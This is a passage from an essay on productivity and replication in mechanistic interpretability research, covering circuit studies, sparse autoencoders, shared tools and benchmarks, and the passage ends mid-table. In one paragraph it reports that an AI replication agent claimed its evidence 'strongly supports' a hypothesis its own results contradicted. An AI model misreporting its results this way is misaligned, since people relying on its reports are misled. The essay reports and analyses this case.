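In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used such interventions to find the neurons and attention heads through which GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, produced gender bias. In early 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a variant to locate where GPT models recall facts, then changed the parameters there so that a model would state a different fact. Later that year, researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research used patching to trace a circuit of 26 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Mosbach and colleagues mention the study by Meng and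 colleagues as an example of an actionable method and the Redwood study for moving beyond toy models.

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of the search for circuits in 2023. They tested their program partly by checking whether it recovered circuits that people had already found by hand, including Redwood's. Redwood's team had thus provided both a technique to automate and a circuit to test the program against. This reuse doesn't show that the circuits were correct.

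Research on superposition started from the neurons with several meanings that Olah and colleagues described in 2020. In September 2022, Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a network can store more features than it has neurons if most features are rarely active. This gave researchers a reason to look for methods that explain each activation using only a few features. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues reported on LessWrong that sparse autoencoders could recover such features from artificial data. In autumn 2023, a group that included Hoagy Cunningham and, separately, a team at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to language models.

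In March 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues combined the two lines of research, using a fast approximation of activation patching to find circuits made of autoencoder features instead of whole attention heads.

The table gives the approximate age of one earlier result that each study depended on, from the dates when the studies first became public.

| Later work | Earlier result it depended on | Age of earlier result |
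|---|---|---|
| Locating and editing facts, February 2022 | Interventions to trace gender bias | 22 months |
| Circuit for completing names, November 2022 | Patching to locate facts | 9 months |
| Automated circuit search, April 2023 | Circuit for completing names | 5 months |
| Superposition in artificial models, September 2022 | Neurons with several meanings | 30 months |
| Autoencoders on artificial data, December 2022 | Superposition in artificial models | 3 months |
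| Anthropic's autoencoder for a one-layer model, October 2023 | Superposition in artificial models | 13 months |
| Circuits of autoencoder features, March 2024 | Autoencoders for language models | 5 months |
| Autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Autoencoder for a one-layer model | 7 months |

Seven of the eight studies depended on a result less than two years old, but in a field that doubled every year, one would expect six by chance. The eight studies are also famous, and we remember the earlier results because somebody built on them. A fair test would start from a random sample of results, most of which may never have been built on.

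Separate groups took up patching, so the later ones benefited from work they had not done themselves, and that kind of help could make a larger field more productive. In the superposition research, Anthropic's researchers were often extending their own earlier results, and Olah had led the 2020 work himself. A single good team could have made those steps without anyone else joining the field. The contributions by Sharkey, Cunningham and their colleagues are better evidence that outsiders could help, particularly since neither group needed a company the size of Anthropic to make progress.

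### Do growing fields stop taking in new ideas?

Researchers in very large fields do not usually reuse recent results quickly. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that when researchers publish more papers in a subject in a year, they concentrate their citations more heavily on papers that are already famous.

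One of their tests compares the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean the order did not change. The correlation was about 0.25 for a subject that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

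Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. People with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors present their work in those terms. And when many new ideas arrive at once, each may get too little attention to spread through the field. If this happened in interpretability, newcomers would mostly add citations to the same old papers, and good results would go unused.

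Mechanistic interpretability is far too small for this to matter much. Khanbayov and Kurban think it might reach 300–500 papers a year by 2027. In Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, a tenfold increase in a subject's papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, after allowing for calendar year and differences between subjects. Growth from 13 labelled papers to 100 would therefore add about 0.08. In a field this small, one new famous essay could change the ranking enough to move the correlation by more than that.

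The effect of a field's size is also hard to separate from that of its age. Chu and Evans accept that small, new fields may try many approaches before settling on a few productive ones, which then help them grow, and they cannot directly rule this out. The rush towards sparse autoencoders after 2023 could be an example. In that case, citations would become more concentrated because researchers had found a method they could share, rather than because they had too much to read.

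They also estimate that the share of papers that disrupt earlier work, meaning that later authors cite them without also citing their references, falls from 49% in a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in one with 100,000. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because as reference lists get longer, later authors become more likely to cite a paper's references too, which lowers its score on the disruption index even if the paper is equally original. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) makes this criticism and notes that the average article had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. The results on famous papers' share of citations do not depend on the index.

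The strongest reason to think Chu and Evans's account might fit is that interpretability researchers also have to follow the much larger literature on language models, training methods and AI safety. Rai and colleagues collected complaints about reinvented techniques, which one would expect if readers were overwhelmed. Nanda's remark about toy arithmetic problems fits too, though newcomers may just be starting with problems that have good tutorials.

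However, the field changed its main methods quickly, which suggests it wasn't stuck on its classics. Within about two years, it moved from tracing circuits by hand to training autoencoders on commercial models, and by 2025 some of its leading researchers openly doubted the autoencoders. But a few influential teams could have caused these changes on their own, so they don't show whether the average newcomer's results were being used. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of results from 2021 and 2023 and check how many of them outside teams had built on two years later.

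## Did the results hold up when others repeated them?

Some published results later turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Nanda told Wiblin that one of his own papers, on whether different small networks learn the same algorithm, needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors. He thinks he believes the third paper, but he isn't entirely sure. Counting papers would give three results here, although at most one of the accounts is correct. Results that fail when other people repeat them should not be counted.

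Repeats also show how easily groups can use each other's work, since a team needs the same things to repeat a study as to build on it: an understanding of the method, the model, the data and often the code. If outsiders took a year to repeat a typical result in 2021 but only a month in 2025, researchers had probably become more useful to one another.

### Measuring replication

Three measures would cover most of this:

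retest share = results that an outside team tested within two years ÷ all results published that year

upheld share = results that held up ÷ results that outside teams tested

repeat lag = months from a result's first public version to its first independent repeat

A repeat is independent here if nobody worked on both studies.

Suppose 50 researchers publish 100 results in a year, and outsiders test 20 of them and find that 15 hold up. Subtracting the five known failures leaves 95 results, or 1.9 per researcher. If the 80 untested results fail just as often, only 75 of the 100 are sound, or 1.5 per researcher. The second figure is a guess, because people tend to test famous results and ones they doubt rather than a random sample.

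Each failed repeat should count against the year in which the result appeared, even if someone discovers the failure three years later. The average time before outsiders repeated a 2025 result would include only the results they repeated quickly, because it leaves out those nobody has repeated yet. Comparing the share of results repeated within twelve months avoids this.

Nobody appears to have calculated these measures for mechanistic interpretability, but a few cases are well documented.

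### The circuit for completing names

Researchers have re-examined one language-model circuit more than any other, the one Redwood Research found in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which it should complete with "Mary". They proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for its ability to do this.

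1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared and record where.
2. Other heads use this signal to steer the last group away from "John".
3. The last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

To test this, they measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". The margin averaged 3.56. They then replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. The circuit alone produced 87% of the margin, a measure researchers call faithfulness.

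The same paper reports a test that the circuit failed. If the 26 heads were the complete mechanism, switching off some of them should do about the same damage to the circuit as to the whole model. The team searched for exceptions and found sets of heads for which the circuit's margin and the model's margin differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original margin. The team had already seen one cause of such gaps when it switched off all the name movers and the margin fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

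Five months later, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reported that a search program had found nine heads, all among the 26 in the circuit. Nine heads chosen at random would all be in the circuit less than once in ten million tries. But Arthur Conmy worked on both studies, and the program looks for heads in much the same way as the researchers did in the earlier one.

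The first independent repeat came eleven months later, in October 2023. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found all its types of head, though one type behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, heads of this type lower the score of whichever name they attend to, which Redwood's team thought might be a way of hedging. In GPT-2 medium, the one active head of this type attended only to the repeated name, and it mattered more to the result than any other head.

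Merullo and colleagues also used the circuit to improve the model. GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of questions about the colours of listed objects correctly, though 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same as for names. Adjusting four heads to make this circuit behave like the one for names raised accuracy to 93.7%. An outside team had used the earlier result to decide what to change, which is stronger evidence than finding the same heads again. It doesn't show that unrelated models share the circuit, since OpenAI trained both versions of GPT-2 in a similar way.

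The 87% score held up less well. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same but varied how they switched off the rest of the model. They tried cutting individual connections instead of whole heads, and substituting activity from one other sentence instead of an average over many. Reasonable choices gave scores ranging from below zero to above 100%. Even with Redwood's general approach, the score depended on whether they averaged the margins before or after calculating percentages. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences.

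Miller and colleagues think the choice of method partly determines which question is being tested, and they don't conclude that the circuit is wrong. Setting a head's output to zero removes anything it contributes to whether the model produces a name, as well as to which name it produces. Substituting an average keeps the first contribution and tests only the second. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different scores for the same circuit.

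The three-step explanation held up less well. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a short sentence about Mary in the middle of the text, so that both names occurred twice. Discarding every repeated name would then leave no name to choose, yet GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time, and the circuit did even better than the model.

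| Text | Model's margin for "Mary" | Circuit's margin | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. It isolates the circuit by removing every path outside it. The second "John" is then the only name that can still reach the heads that detect repetition, so these heads always mark John as the one to avoid, which in effect gives the circuit the answer. The new circuits the team found on the altered texts contained every head of the original, plus some extra connections.

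Other studies agree on the heads but add complications. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the task and found close agreement with the original account, with subtle differences depending on which name came first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to find circuits on one kind of sentence, then tested them on other kinds. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on that kind of sentence and −0.62 on sentences with three. The first score was already so low that the results may reflect the search method as much as GPT-2.

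Later teams confirmed the 2022 paper's list of heads, but they showed that the 87% figure depends on the procedure and found that the simple rule doesn't explain what the model does with slightly different sentences. A replication study should list each paper's main claims in advance and score them separately, because a single pass or fail for the whole paper would hide most of these differences.

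### Quick repeats of sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues published their sparse autoencoder for a one-layer language model on 4 October 2023. Nanda repeated the work within the month and described it in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He released his code and trained autoencoders so others could reuse them.

The repeat also taught the original team about a problem with very wide autoencoders. Most features in them almost never switched on and had no obvious meaning, which wasted most of the autoencoder's capacity. Nanda found that almost all of these features responded to the same direction in the model's activity, so they were nearly copies of one another. The same direction appeared when he trained from a different random starting point, which he considered the strangest result of all. Anthropic cited the finding when it returned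 to the problem in an informal update.

A lag of less than a month suggests that work passed easily between groups, but Nanda was an unusual outsider because he had worked at Anthropic and co-written its 2021 paper on small transformers. A newcomer without that background might have taken much longer.

A group that included Hoagy Cunningham published its autoencoders for language models a few weeks before Anthropic did. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of that group calls the overlap a form of replication, because both teams had arrived at similar techniques but applied them to different parts of the model. Two teams reaching the same method is good evidence that it works, but it also means their work was partly duplicated, which counts against productivity because one team could have spent those months on something else.

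Repeats on other models gave slightly different results. *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* followed Anthropic's method with a few changes and found that, beyond the model's first layer, few features simply switched on for one token, whereas many of Anthropic's had. The technique clearly worked for other people, but it was much less certain that its features were the units the model really uses. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no clear evidence of having found the "true features". The features might only be a convenient way of describing the model.

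### The case against autoencoders in 2025

Several teams tested these larger claims in 2025. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. If the features were there to be found, repeated training should uncover mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful breakdown of a model's activity but not a complete list of what the model uses, which is close to the possibility Anthropic had raised.

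Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random parameters. The resulting features often scored about as readable as those from trained models in automated tests, in which a language model describes each feature and then tries to predict when it switches on. A defender can answer that a random network still receives ordinary text and its activity still carries information about which words are present, so a feature for one word may be real. Still, the result means that readable features alone are poor evidence about what a model learned in training.

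Other teams tested whether autoencoders beat simpler tools. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well a method detects a concept in the activity of Google's Gemma 2 models and how well it steers the models towards that concept. Autoencoders did much worse than simpler methods on both tasks. Prompting the model worked best for steering. For detection, a strong method was to subtract the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

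Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that its autoencoders did worse than probes at recognising harmful requests, and announced in March 2025 that it would give autoencoders lower priority. Nanda told Wiblin about a fault called feature absorption, in which an autoencoder learns a concept such as "starts with E but isn't the word elephant" because doing so lets it use fewer features at once. He thought researchers could fix the fault with effort.

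Supporters had answers to some of these results. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. After they removed such features, steering worked two to three times as well and came close to methods that learn from labelled examples. The AxBench result therefore depends partly on how people choose features, although the choosing is still an extra step. Nanda still thought autoencoders were useful for open-ended searches, such as the contest to find a hidden objective.

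A result can replicate even if the method behind it loses to a simpler tool. Nobody in 2025 showed that Anthropic's 2023 features had been a mistake, and anyone could still train an autoencoder and get readable ones, but the method was less useful than people had hoped. That shortfall would show up in a measure of progress on a practical task but not in a count of upheld results.

### Repeating attribution graphs

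Circuit tracing produces a diagram called an attribution graph. To draw one, researchers replace part of the model's computation with a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute that approximates it with sparse features. Anthropic published the method on 27 March 2025 with examples from an 18-layer model, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper.

An open version of the method appeared on 29 May. Johnny Lin of the interpretability platform Neuronpedia explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that it came from a collaboration with Anthropic and people on its fellowship programme. On 6 August, Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) announced a joint report on the method, with repeats and extensions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The report as a whole isn't independent,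 because Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who wrote it with colleagues, had also led the original work.

Goodfire also repeated the method independently. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* concludes that transcoders can find interesting structure with little human guidance but may break a computation into different pieces than other methods do. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated one of the Anthropic case studies using the model's ordinary neurons and got similar results. This supports the account of how the model works but weakens the case for transcoders, because researchers may be able to reach some of the same conclusions without training them.

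The table shows how much the measured lag depends on the definition of a repeat.

| Result | First public | First repeat of any kind | First repeat without a shared author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for completing names | November 2022 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Autoencoder for a one-layer model | October 2023 | under 1 month | under 1 month |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | at most 4 months | at most 10 months |

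Three famous results are too few to establish a trend. The results with the longest and shortest lags were published less than a year apart, so the difference in lag probably has more to do with the work involved than with the size of the field. Nanda could train an autoencoder on a small model by himself, while a team needed many separate experiments to find the circuit for names.

### Tests with a known answer

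Repeating studies one at a time is slow, and the results can be hard to compare. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) notes that each paper's code usually fixes its own way of switching off parts of a model, and that changing this choice alone can reverse the ranking of two methods for finding circuits. Shared benchmarks let researchers test many methods on the same tasks with the same scoring rules. The paper describes two, MIB and InterpBench, which both use fixed datasets.

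The most convincing benchmarks use models whose workings people already know. Miller and colleagues experimented with tiny transformers that a program had compiled from written instructions, so they knew the correct circuits. Earlier researchers had reported that three automated search methods recovered these circuits only in part. But they had scored the methods against a list of the connections that matter when activity is set to zero, while the methods themselves substituted activity from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same procedure for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

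Similar tests exist for autoencoders, including one listed on Neuronpedia with 16,000 artificial features, which lets researchers count how many an autoencoder finds. In the benchmark MIB, Aaron Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses. A good score on artificial features may therefore be weak evidence that an autoencoder will work well on real models, though a poor score is a clear reason to doubt it.

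### Checking many papers at once

The broadest check so far used AI agents. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten written by people and twenty produced by an AI agent. Half of the agent's pieces tried to repeat published studies, and the other half investigated open questions. Another agent inspected and ran the code, tried to reproduce the results and tested whether the findings carried over to new settings.

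More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but the test was strict. The agent worked through a list of checks three times and passed an item only if it passed on every run. Most failures came from code that wouldn't run properly, often because of missing software packages, errors in loading a model or mismatched data shapes. In the human-written group, one repository lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. Both faults make a study harder to repeat, but neither shows that its conclusions are false.

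The agents also made mistakes that would be dangerous in a replication project. One agent trying to repeat the name circuit study reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the margin. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents sometimes repeat conclusions they remember from training data. If so, automated replications will confirm the findings of famous papers too often.

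Human reviewers found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The checking agent found 67 of those and 51 others, which suggests that people miss many problems too. But the reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer.

*Mechanist*, an AI research system by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who led the Redwood study), attempted to reproduce 16 recent papers on nine topics. Three human experts and two language models scored its attempts and those of two other AI systems, and *Mechanist* came first. The scores measure how well each system carried out the research, not how many of the 16 papers were correct, since a system can fail to reproduce a correct result.

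### Why more failures may mean more checking

Results in a small field can look reliable because few people have time to check them. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had about 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. That left about 33 people elsewhere to check Anthropic's work and one another's while doing their own research.

The number of failures that people know about depends on how many results they test:

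known failures = results published × retest share × failure rate among those tested

In this invented field, the work becomes more reliable while its reputation gets worse.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 200 |
| Results published | 20 | 200 |
| Share of results that are sound | 50% | 65% |
| Share that outsiders retest | 5% | 30% |
| Expected known failures | 0.5 | 21 |
| Known failures per 100 results | 2.5 | 10.5 |
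| Results per researcher, minus known failures | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Sound results per researcher | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Known failures per 100 results quadruple because outsiders test six times as large a share of the results. Subtracting only the known failures makes output per researcher appear to fall by about 8%, even though sound results per researcher rise by 30%. The negative findings about autoencoders in 2025 could also reflect more testing. By then, hundreds of people could train an autoencoder, and many had a reason to check whether it worked.

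A larger field doesn't necessarily check more results. Much of the checking has gone to the circuit for names. Seven of the thirteen circuit-finding methods in Seth and colleagues' software have been tried only on that task in GPT-2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), published nearly four years after the original study, uses the same circuit to test a new account of how models compensate when researchers switch heads off. A well-understood test case is useful, but further studies of it don't raise the retest share, which counts each result once.

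Repeating a random sample of results would give a fairer picture. Bai and colleagues' reviewers often needed more than 3.35 hours to review a human-written project. At that rate, 100 results from each of 2021, 2023 and 2025 would take at least 1,000 hours, roughly half a year of one person's work, and having two people check each result would double that. The reviewers would need to run each study with the software versions of its time, or older studies would fail more often just because their libraries had changed.

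## What do released tools and datasets show?

When Nanda repeated Anthropic's first autoencoder study, he also published code and trained autoencoders that other people could use. A release like this is the output of one group and an input to every group that uses it. Its cost is spread over all its users, so shared tools are the likeliest way for growth to raise output per researcher:

average hours saved per researcher = share who use the tool × hours each user saves − (hours spent building and maintaining it ÷ number of researchers)

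If the field doubles and the same share of researchers use the tool, each user saves as much time as before, and the time spent building the tool, per researcher, halves.

Tools are also the easiest output to count twice. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year. One of them then starts working full time on a library that lets the other nine write 1.5 papers each. The field now produces 13.5 papers, 4.5 of them because of the library. Crediting the library with another 4.5 papers would raise the total to 18 but count those papers twice. The simplest rule is to leave the tool out of the total and keep its maker in the headcount.

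### The main releases

| Release | Date | Made by | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | August 2022 | Neel Nanda | Code for reading and changing a model's activations |
| Pythia | April 2023 | EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group | Language models of many sizes, with copies saved throughout training |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | Johnny Lin | A website for browsing features and, since 2025, attribution graphs |
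| SAELens | 2024 | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and others | Code for training and loading sparse autoencoders |
| nnsight and NDIF | July 2024 (paper) | A team led from Northeastern University | Code for experiments inside models, and a shared service that runs them |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 models |
| circuit-tracer | May 2025 | Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Decode Research | Code for drawing and testing attribution graphs |
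| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models |

*Pythia* (2023) released models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters so that researchers could study how models change with training and size. Olsson and colleagues needed many models, with copies saved during training, to show that induction heads form early in training, and few people outside a large company had these. With Pythia, an outsider could study a similar question without training a model.

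The main benefit of nnsight is access to models that are too large for a researcher's own computers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows an experiment that sets three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model to a high value. It takes six lines of ordinary code or three with nnsight, a small saving. But a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over many machines. NDIF keeps large models running for many people to share. A researcher writes the experiment on a laptop and sends it to NDIF, which runs it and returns the results.

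Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set of autoencoders had limited research outside industry. Their release removed that cost for researchers studying Gemma 2. It covered every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended this in *Gemma Scope 2* to five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind announced the new set on 19 December 2025 and said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it also has more autoencoders for the chat versions of the models.

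Several of these tools depend on earlier ones. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) loads models through TransformerLens or nnsight, and one set of its transcoders comes from Gemma Scope. People can run circuit-tracer on Neuronpedia's website without writing code. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page gives instructions for loading the autoencoders with SAELens. By August 2025, Neuronpedia's list of additions to circuit-tracer included an EleutherAI library for training transcoders on modest hardware.

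Some of the work overlapped. Hanna and colleagues name three libraries for training sparse dictionaries, a family that includes autoencoders, and mention that EleutherAI published its own version of the circuit-tracing method at about the same time they published theirs.

A few people produced a lot of this shared infrastructure. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, helped make circuit-tracer, and its GitHub account hosts SAELens. McAleese's list gives the group two full-time equivalents in 2025. In a count of papers, most of the group's contribution would appear only as other people's output.

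### What usage figures measure

There are four common measures of how widely people use a tool.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | People who clicked a bookmark button on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Nobody has to run the code to click, and few people remove a star later |
| Downloads | Installations of the software, or copies of a trained model | Automatic tests and online notebooks download the same files repeatedly |
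| Dependent projects | Other software that requires the tool | Abandoned and classroom projects count, and requirements pass from one tool to the next |
| Papers that report using it | Studies in which the tool played some part | Authors may mention a tool that saved them ten minutes and omit one they relied on |

Stars are the easiest figure to find. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open software, recorded 954 stars and 216 forks (copies people make to change or keep the code) for TransformerLens in May 2024. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens* page showed 2,593 stars in April 2026. SourcePulse showed 626 stars for nnsight in August 2025, when TransformerLens had about 2,000.

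The star count for TransformerLens grew 2.7-fold in under two years, but this exaggerates the growth in current interest because the count almost never falls. The library gained about 46 stars a month between August 2022 and May 2024 and about 71 a month from then until April 2026, an increase of a little more than half. The number of interpretability researchers probably grew faster than that, but dividing stars by headcount would not give a usage rate, because stars also come from students and programmers who never do research in the field.

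Download counts depend heavily on how people work. A student using a free online notebook may have to reinstall a library every session, so thirty evenings of work can add thirty downloads. A laboratory that installs it once on a shared computer adds one download, even if twenty people use it. If more users moved to online notebooks, downloads could multiply without any new users.

The number of dependent projects is a better measure of reuse, because their authors wrote code that needs the tool. But a project that requires circuit-tracer usually installs TransformerLens too, even if its author has never used TransformerLens directly, so adding up the dependents of each tool would count that project twice. Because the author benefits from both tools, one could instead count each project once and list every tool it depends on, directly or indirectly.

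Of the four measures, papers that report using a tool are the best for research. TransformerLens lists such work in its *Gallery*, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, builds on Gemma Scope 2, which had been released about five months earlier. But a project's own list can miss papers that nobody remembers to add, and the number of papers using a tool rises as the field grows, even if the share of researchers using it stays constant. A more informative measure would be the share of papers in a random sample that could not have been done without the tool.

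Even then, like any count of reuse, the figure would not give the time each user saved.

### The time needed to find a circuit

A better measure is the researcher time needed for a fixed task, such as finding a circuit, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. If the required quality stays the same, a fall from 300 hours to 100 means that one person can complete three times as many such tasks in the same time. Circuits are the best test case because researchers have applied several generations of methods to the same one, the circuit that completes names in GPT-2 small.

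*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out the workflow that researchers had been following by hand.

1. Choose a behaviour, write sentences that bring it out, and choose a score for how strongly the model shows it.
2. Decide how finely to divide the model, for example into whole attention heads or single neurons.
3. Use activation patching again and again to remove every part and connection that the behaviour doesn't need.

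Someone then has to work out what each remaining part does. No published figure seems to exist for the hours Redwood's team spent on all this in 2022.

In April 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with a program called ACDC. It works backwards from the model's output. At each connection, it substitutes activity from a version of the sentence with different names, then measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, the program permanently removes the connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail. The run that found nine of the circuit's 26 heads took 8 minutes on one graphics processor, using 50 sentences and a coarser division of the model. Larger runs sometimes took several hours.

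In those 8 minutes, the program did not reproduce the full result of the manual study, because it missed the heads that lower the score of the names they attend to. With a lower threshold it found them, but it also returned many heads that the manual study had not documented. A researcher therefore had to try several thresholds and judge the results, and still had to explain what the heads did.

The tool made one new kind of test possible. Heimersheim and Janiak had found a circuit in a small model that completes the documentation of computer programs. They suspected that a set of fewer than 40 connections mattered most, but had no software for switching connections off one at a time. Conmy and colleagues used the tool to test the set. A measure of hours saved would miss this test, because nobody had been doing it before.

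Later methods cut the computing time by estimating the effect of each swap instead of performing it. Attribution patching uses a formula that Seth and colleagues write out for each connection:

estimated effect = (activity on the original sentence − activity on the altered one) × rate at which the score changes with that activity

If the activity differs by 2 units and the score rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimate is 0.6. One backward pass gives the rates for all connections, whereas ACDC has to run the model again for each connection. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates matched known circuits better than ACDC overall, although ACDC did better in one comparison.

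The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate. If the score stopped rising after the first unit in the example, the true effect would be 0.3, half the estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for such curves, which raises the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

Even with corrections like this, the automated part of the search now takes very little time. A method from *Information Flow Routes* (2024) took 5 seconds on the name task, about a hundredth of ACDC's time. The gap widens in larger models. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC needed about five hours to find a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while attribution patching needed less than ten seconds.

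| Method | Task | Computer time | Researcher time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching by hand, 2022 | Name circuit, GPT-2 small | Not reported | Not reported |
| ACDC, 2023 | Same circuit, 9 of 26 heads | 8 minutes | Not reported |
| Information flow routes, 2024 | Same behaviour | 5 seconds | Not reported |
| Attribution graphs, 2025 | One short prompt to Claude | Not reported | A few hours |

The last two speed-ups differ greatly in value to a researcher. Suppose finding and explaining a circuit by hand takes 300 hours, including 200 hours of patching. Fully automating the patching cuts the job to 100 hours, which triples the number of circuits a person can study. Cutting the program's running time from 8 minutes to 5 seconds then saves less than 8 minutes out of 100 hours. The faster methods matter mostly to people who want circuits for thousands of prompts or for much larger models.

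People still have to do most of the remaining work. ACDC and the usual forms of attribution patching need pairs of sentences that differ only in the relevant respect. These pairs already exist for the name task, but Seth and colleagues argue that the difficulty of making them for other data has largely confined the search for circuits to a few standard tasks. They also point out that each method tends to come with its own code and file format, so comparing two methods requires extra code to connect them. Their library, CircuitKIT, puts thirteen methods behind one interface and lets users go from a model to a tested circuit in four lines of code. It came out in July 2026, too late to affect output from 2020 to 2025.

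Attribution graphs removed some of the preparation. With circuit-tracer, a user supplies one prompt and doesn't need a set of sentences or a special score. The program calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and removes those with weak effects. The user then reads passages that activate each remaining feature, names the feature, and groups features that seem to have the same function. To check the explanation, the user changes some features.

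Hanna and colleagues did this in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, using the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They reversed the features for Texas and strengthened those for California. The model's most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Naming and grouping features is slow. Hanna and colleagues call it "highly manual", and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, even though the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Naming and grouping may since have become faster, because Neuronpedia offers labels written by a language model and Lin announced a more concise labelling method in June 2025.

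Comparing "a few hours" with the 2022 study is unfair because Redwood's team explained how GPT-2 small handles a whole class of sentences, while an attribution graph explains one prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one account of a task. If a researcher needed 30 graphs at three hours each to cover a class of sentences, they would spend 90 hours before trying to combine them.

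A trial could measure how much time the tools save. Groups of similarly experienced researchers would study the same unexplained behaviour, with each group given the tools of one year: 2022, 2023 or 2025. Each group would work until it could predict, to a set accuracy, how switching off parts of the model would affect its behaviour on sentences the group had not seen. The organiser would record researchers' hours separately from computing time. The trial could not reuse the name circuit, because everyone in the field knows the answer.

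### Hours saved by one release

The following figures are invented to show what a calculation for a single library would have to include. Without the library, each research group would spend 150 hours writing its own code. With it, a group spends 20 hours learning to use it, and the makers spend 10 hours answering that group's questions. Building the library takes 900 hours, and maintaining it for two years takes another 600.

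| Hours over two years | 10 groups | 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
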